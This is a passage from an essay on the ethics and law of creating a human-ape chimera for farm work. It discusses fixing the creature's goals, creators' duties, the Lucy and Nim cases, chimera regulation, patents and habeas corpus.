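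This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify fixing a creature's love of hoeing. Parents have to raise a child in some language, but they don't have to stop her from learning another. Creators similarly have to choose a creature's first goals, but they don't have to prevent those goals from changing. They may have to protect its ability to reconsider more firmly than any particular desire, because it would need that ability to discover their other mistakes. A worker might ask for treatment that would make its love of hoeing permanent. There is a case for respecting that choice if it is careful and well informed, but a much weaker case for letting the worker make it for its grandchildren.

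A better argument for fixing some of a creature's goals is that other people need protection. Bradley and Saad (2025) write in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that morally acceptable development has to avoid both creating artificial systems that threaten humanity and mistreating those that deserve moral concern. Leaving a creature's goals open helps avoid mistreatment but can increase the threat to humanity. Schwitzgebel and Garza ask whether a creature's freedom to explore should extend to abhorrent values such as Nazism. They call this a tricky question and note that it also arises for human children.

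Most people could not bear to torture a child, and we don't think this makes them less free. A creator could reasonably try to give a new species the same aversion. In the worked example, fixing a goal makes sense when p is high, and we have much better reason to believe that torture is wrong than that hoeing is a good life. Feeling certain isn't enough, since many slaveholders felt certain too. A limit is safer if very different moral traditions accept it, if it forbids only a narrow range of acts, and if the creators would accept it for themselves.

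"Never act against human interests" fails this test, because it would leave a worker unable to defend itself against a violent foreman. Schwitzgebel allows an exception to his view if creating one safe, obedient mind were the only way to save humanity, but a shortage of farm workers is not that kind of emergency. If the creatures are no stronger than we are, we can also protect ourselves with laws and police, as we do from other people, whose values nobody has fixed.

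Openness also makes a creature easier to exploit. A worker that is open to argument can be persuaded by a swindler as well as a friend, and the last row of the table shows that enough manipulation would make locking its goals the better policy. But a mind that anyone can change isn't open in Schwitzgebel and Garza's sense. Their imaginary butler Robo-Jeeves adopts every opinion of whoever is logged in as his owner, so his values can change overnight without his thinking for himself.

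Creators could make a worker's basic desires respond to a year of experience rather than a single conversation. This would protect the worker from most swindlers but make it slower to correct real mistakes. It would protect the worker less from the company, which could control what it saw and heard all year. The worker would need to hear from people who gain nothing from its work, and someone other than the company would have to decide whether a worker that wanted to leave the fields had been misled or had discovered that the company was wrong.

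## What would its creators and the law owe it?

Someone would have to judge whether a worker that wanted to leave the fields had been misled. Someone would also have to raise the worker, find it companions, treat its illnesses and pay for its old age. We usually expect parents to do these things, but the farm-work creature's mother is an ape that can't do most of them, so the obvious candidate is the company.

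### Do creators owe more than strangers do?

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that anyone who makes an artificial mind like a human's owes it more than they owe a human stranger. Their argument works equally well for a living creature, and goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who deliberately brings a being into existence is responsible for the fact that it exists and has needs.
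2. If they also choose its features, they are partly responsible for how well its life can go.
3. People owe more to those whose situation they have caused than they owe to strangers.
4. So a creator owes its creature more than it owes a stranger with the same moral status.

The third step is familiar from ordinary life. Anyone who sees a swimmer in trouble should help if they can, but the man who took her out in his boat has a much stronger duty to bring her back.

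The company might reply that the worker is the one in debt, because it owes the company its existence. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt. They imagine a robot with a human-like mind that costs $10 a month to maintain. After two years its owner decides to spend the money on a magazine instead, and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. Some people defend eating humanely raised beef in a similar way, arguing that the steer had a good life and would never have existed if the rancher hadn't planned to kill it.

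Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure whether the argument works for steers, but they reject it for a being with a human-like mind. In their example, Ana and Vijay have a son who lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather buy a boat than keep supporting him. Nobody else can easily take him, so they kill him painlessly. They would never have had him if they had known they would have to pay until he was eighteen, but that is obviously no defence for killing him. If the farm-work creature has the moral status of a child, the company can't use this defence either.

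The comparison with parents is closest while the worker is young and couldn't survive without the company. An ordinary parent's duties shrink as the child grows up, but the company chose to make a worker that will always have roughly the mind of a ten-year-old, so its duties might last for the worker's whole life. Schwitzgebel and Garza also compare creators to employers and gods. They think employers usually owe too little to be a good model, and that gods are a better one when a creator controls a being's surroundings and its basic level of happiness. A company that chose its workers' moods and owned the farm, the school and the clinic would have much of this control.

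A creator's duties can include repairing its creature's design. *Schwitzgebel On Our Moral Duties To Artificial Intelligences* (Chopra, 2015) quotes Schwitzgebel's view that a creator is partly to blame if its creature wants things that are bad for it, and must do something about those desires. If a created worker hoes until its hands bleed, a neighbour might only have to tell it to stop, but the company that made it would have to pay for treatment, and perhaps for research to find one.

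Simpler creatures would have weaker claims. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, suggest that makers of artificial life may owe their creations something like what an owner owes a pet or a parent owes a child. The pet model might suit an early batch of workers that never learned to talk. Even then, it would be wrong for the company to abandon them once it had a better version.

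### Lucy and Nim

Two chimpanzees show how badly things can go when people raise an animal for a life they don't intend to support permanently. Lucy, born in 1964, grew up in Oklahoma as the adopted daughter of the psychotherapist Maurice Temerlin and his wife Jane. She learned about a hundred signs and made tea for visitors. By age twelve she was too strong to live in a house, and in 1977 the Temerlins sent her to the Gambia to learn to live among other chimpanzees.

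Lucy had spent nearly all her life with people. She didn't know how to find food in a forest, and she kept signing to humans for help. Janis Carter, a student who had planned to stay for a few weeks, lived for years on an island with Lucy and several other chimpanzees, trying to teach them to forage. Lucy eventually learned. In 1987 Carter found Lucy's remains on the island, and nobody has established how she died.

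In 1973 researchers at Columbia University took Nim Chimpsky from his mother when he was a few days old and placed him with a family in New York to test whether a chimpanzee could learn language. He learned about 125 signs from a succession of teachers, but Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who ran the project, concluded that he never used them to make sentences. When the project ended in 1977, Nim went back to a cage in Oklahoma. In 1982 his owners sold him to a laboratory that tested vaccines. After a public outcry, an animal charity bought him and took him to a ranch in Texas, where at first he lived without other chimpanzees. He died there in 2000.

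Two cases are too few to show how often such upbringings fail, and both animals had ape minds. The farm-work creature could hold a conversation, so it might fit in with people much better than Lucy did. But if people rejected it, it would be less able to go and live with apes, as Lucy could in principle, and the first of its kind would have no community of its own.

Nim's life also shows that affection is not enough to protect a creature. Many of the people who raised him loved him, but none had the legal power to stop the sale.

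### What a worker would need

The company should have several workers of about the same age before it lets any of them grow up, because a single worker would have nobody like itself to learn from or confide in. If the company made one worker and later made a second as a companion for the first, it would owe the second everything it owed the first, and one of them would probably outlive the other.

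Linda MacDonald Glenn, who welcomed a rethinking of moral status, asks whether scientists would have a duty to help a new sentient chimera survive as "a de novo endangered species", and whether this duty would be like a parent's. A single chimera is hardly a species, and since it couldn't pass on its mixture of cells, only the company could make more. The creature might want there to be others, and that would be a reason to consider making them. But the prospect of its kind dying out wouldn't be enough reason by itself, since nobody would be worse off if the company cared for the last worker and closed the laboratory.

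Reproduction raises harder problems. According to Devolder and colleagues, the UK Academy of Medical Sciences and an American advisory committee both recommended against letting human-animal chimeras breed, but neither gave ethical reasons. One worry is that animal sperm might fertilise a human egg, though the embryo probably wouldn't survive. The law professor Hank Greely has suggested sterilising chimeras, separating the sexes, or making only one sex. These precautions are ordinary for mice, but sterilising a being with the moral status of a person without its consent would be a serious wrong. By making only one sex, its creators would decide in advance that none of these beings could have children together.

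If workers had young, some might be human. A human baby would presumably be a legal person from birth, even if the law still treated its parents as the company's livestock.

A worker would also need a way to leave service, and permission alone wouldn't be enough. Sethe's idea that a being made for a purpose might first pay off its debts would be easy to abuse. If the company says that a worker cost $200,000 to make and credits it with $20,000 a year in wages, the worker could leave after ten years. But if the company also charges it $15,000 a year for food and lodging, the debt falls by only $5,000 a year and takes forty years to pay off, which could be most of the worker's life. Since the worker never agreed to the expense, the company should bear it, as parents bear the cost of having a child. Yudkowsky's demand that creators do their best to free such beings would then mean providing savings,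 training and somewhere else to live.

Finally, a worker should be able to change its own nature. If it wanted to weaken its love of hoeing, its doctor would need to know which genes and cells the company had altered, so the company couldn't treat the design as a trade secret. The worker would also need an independent guardian to help it decide, because a being with the mind of a ten-year-old might agree to anything a friendly technician proposed. Because companies go bankrupt, the company would have to set aside the money for this before the worker was born. Every American state already lets people create a trust for the care of a pet, so the legal means exist.

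### Would the company be allowed to make one?

Most of the law on chimeras is about whether scientists may make them. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, as amended in 2008, regulates "human admixed embryos". These include human embryos with added animal cells, and any other embryo that contains both human and animal DNA if the animal DNA doesn't predominate. Researchers need a licence to create one, must stop growing it within 14 days, and may never put it in the womb of a woman or an animal.

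If the company added enough human stem cells to an ape embryo to make 60% of its DNA human, it could never legally let that worker be born in Britain. At 30%, the embryo would instead fall under the law on animal experiments, even if most of the human cells were going to end up in the brain. The company still couldn't go ahead in Britain, because the government doesn't license experiments on great apes. Devolder and colleagues report that the European Union banned such experiments in 2013.

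Until March 2019, Japan forbade scientists to grow animal embryos with human cells for more than 14 days or to transfer them to a womb. Its science ministry then lifted these limits for transfers to animals, so researchers with official approval may now let such chimeras be born. The International Society for Stem Cell Research also accepts some such experiments in its guidelines, whose main rules on chimeras date from 2021. It recommends that researchers proceed in stages, check where the human cells have gone, and try to confine them to one organ. The guidelines prohibit putting a human-animal embryo in the womb of a human or a great ape, and breeding chimeras that might have human eggs or sperm. The makers of the farm-work creature would therefore break the guidelines before it was born, but these are a professional code and not a law.

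The United States has no general federal ban. The National Institutes of Health doesn't fund research that adds human stem cells to very early monkey or ape embryos, according to Devolder and colleagues, but a private company wouldn't need its money. Louisiana and Arizona have their own criminal laws against some human-animal mixtures. In March 2025 Representative Chris Smith of New Jersey introduced a bill for a national ban, the *Human-Animal Chimera Prohibition Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). A similar bill from 2021 died in committee (LegiScan, 2021), and the new one was still before the House Judiciary Committee in its latest PolicySoup listing (2025).

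The bill covers any "nonhuman life form" engineered to have human facial features or a brain that comes wholly or mostly from human neural tissue. Anyone who knowingly made one could go to prison for ten years. If they profited, they would also pay a civil fine of $1 million or twice their gross gain, whichever was greater. The bill would probably cover the farm-work creature if human cells made up more than half of its brain.

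But the bill also makes it a crime to "transport or receive for any purpose" a prohibited chimera, with no exception for rescue. If the police raided the company and found forty workers, a sanctuary that knowingly took them in across state lines could be committing the same offence as the people who made them. The bill doesn't provide for the workers' care either.

The rule on faces could also do harm. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that a designed being's appearance should prompt people to treat it as its moral status requires. A creature with a child's mind and an ape's face might get less sympathy than it deserved, so giving it a more human face could help it.

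The American bill isn't alone in neglecting the creature's own welfare. Ishii (2026), in *Beyond human dignity concerns*, finds that the United States, Japan and China all generally require measures to prevent chimeras that might acquire human-like dignity or impair human dignity. They differ much more in their concern for the animals' wellbeing. Rules against creating such a creature sometimes fail, and people would then need rules for how to treat it.

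Chomanski doubts that making willing servants should be a crime, even if it is immoral. He returns to the professor who manipulates a student into an academic career, and imagines someone locking the professor in a closet as punishment. Most of us would think this went too far, and Chomanski argues that the state would be similarly excessive if it imprisoned someone for designing a contented servant. He allows a possible exception for extremely servile beings.

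Chomanski's comparison is more convincing about designing a creature's desires than about what happens to the creature afterwards. A student with a bad adviser can change her mind, draw a salary and call the police, but a created worker that the law treats as property can do none of these things. Parents don't need the state's permission to have a child, but they can go to prison for starving one. Someone could therefore agree with Chomanski about creation and still want criminal penalties for companies that neglect what they create.

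### Could the company own or patent it?

In December 1997, Newman and Rifkin applied for a patent on part-human creatures. Their application, which they made public the following April, is the best-known test of whether anyone could patent such a creature. *Rifkin Files Human-Chimp Chimaera Patent* (Weiss, 1998) reports that Newman never meant to make the creatures. He wanted to block such research and make the courts reconsider patents on living things. The Patent Office based its policy against patenting humans on the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, but it had never had to decide how human an animal must be for the policy to apply.

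Patent officials normally don't comment on pending applications, but the commissioner, Bruce Lehman, called a press conference within hours of reading this one and promised that his office would never patent half-human "monsters" (Dowie, *Gods and Monsters*, 2004). In June 1999 the office rejected the application, partly because the claimed invention "embraces a human being" (BioCentury, *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit*, 1999). It rejected the claims again in February 2005. John Doll, a deputy commissioner, admitted that he didn't think anyone could separate humans from non-humans by "crude percentages" (Animal People, *Patent on hybrid human denied*, 2005).

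The rejection is weaker evidence about the farm-work creature than it seems. The published application, *Chimeric embryos and animals containing human cells*, covers any mammalian embryo grown from a mixture of cells if at least one of them is human, from a pig embryo with one human cell to a human embryo with one pig cell. The office could refuse such a broad claim without deciding the cases in between. Newman and Rifkin didn't appeal, and Crouch (2005), in *USPTO*, points out that they set no legal precedent, since the examiner said that similar claims might fare differently.

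In 2011, Congress wrote the US patent office's policy into permanent law, barring patents on any claim "directed to or encompassing a human organism". The office's manual, *Patent Eligible Subject Matter* (USPTO, 2019), tells examiners to apply this to the broadest reasonable reading of a claim, but gives no test for when a mixture becomes a human organism. Non-human animals that don't occur in nature have been patentable since 1987, and the congressman behind the ban said it wouldn't affect patents on animals with human genes. A company might get a patent if it described its worker as a chimpanzee with some human brain cells, but would be more likely to fail if it honestly described the worker as a being with a child's mind that grew largely from human cells.

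A patent only lets its holder stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years. People don't need one to own an animal. If the company failed to get a patent, its competitors could copy the worker, but the company could still sell it.

California's Assembly recently voted unanimously for a bill to ban the sale of genetically modified animals, with penalties of at least $5,000. The bill died in August 2026 because the chair of a Senate committee never brought it up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Effort to ban genetically modified animals dies in California Legislature* (2026). It was aimed at novelties like glowing rabbits, and it's unclear whether it would have covered a chimera.

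### Could a court set it free?

A worker that wanted to leave could ask a court for habeas corpus, the procedure by which a judge orders a jailer to justify holding someone. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has tried this for animals, including Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo who had passed a mirror test by touching a mark on her own head. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled against Happy by five votes to two. The majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. It feared that a ruling for Happy would call farming, pet ownership and medical research into question, and said that any change should come from the legislature.

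In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar case about five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. It held that the state's habeas corpus law applies only to persons, and that an animal isn't a person no matter how sophisticated its mind is.

Neither court had to define a human being, because nobody thought the elephants were human. The farm-work creature's lawyer would have to raise that question. Showing that the creature could talk, keep promises and explain why it wanted to leave would do little good, since the Colorado court made mental abilities irrelevant. Biological evidence, such as the number of human cells in its brain, would help more. On this point the courts follow the view that moral status depends on species, which has difficulty with mixed-species creatures, rather than the view that it depends on the mind.

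The Thirteenth Amendment might offer another route, because it forbids slavery and involuntary servitude without using the word "person". But in 2012 a federal court in California dismissed a suit on behalf of five performing orcas because it read the amendment as protecting only humans. The worker would again have to prove that it was human enough, though here it could cite the Patent Office's use of the amendment.

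Some US states have tried to decide in advance what can be a legal person. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to non-human animals, artificial intelligence, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. A 2024 Utah law also excludes plants, bodies of water and the weather. Neither law includes a rule for classifying a being whose cells come from two species.

So nearly everything depends on which side of the line a judge puts the worker. The table shows roughly what would follow in an American state with no special law on chimeras.

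| What happens to the worker | If it counts as an animal | If it counts as a human being |
|---|---|---|
| A foreman beats it | Probably a cruelty offence | Assault |
| It hoes all year without pay | Lawful unless the work is cruel | Illegal |
| The company sells it | Usually lawful | A serious crime |
| A laboratory wants to experiment on it | An animal research committee decides | The worker or its guardian must consent |
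| The company has it put down painlessly | Usually lawful | Homicide |
| It asks a court to release it | The court dismisses the case | The court can hear the case |

A few rules would help a worker that counted as an animal. American research laboratories must look after the psychological wellbeing of primates, but that rule wouldn't cover a worker on a farm. Since 2015 the United States has listed all chimpanzees, including captive ones, as endangered, which restricts killing or selling them. If the worker counted as a chimpanzee, this listing could be its best protection, although it would protect the worker as a member of a rare species, not as someone with a claim to its own life.

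Neither column suits the worker well. As an animal it could be sold, while full adult rights would let it sign a contract it didn't understand. The legal arrangement for human children and adults with severe cognitive disabilities would suit it better. Nobody owns them, and a guardian makes some decisions for them under a court's supervision. A legislature could extend this to any being that can talk and understand a promise, whatever kind of cells it has. It could also require anyone who made such a being to fund its care for life, and let a sanctuary take it in legally. It would be best to pass such a law before the first worker was born, since companies that already owned thousands of workers would have a lot to lose from it.
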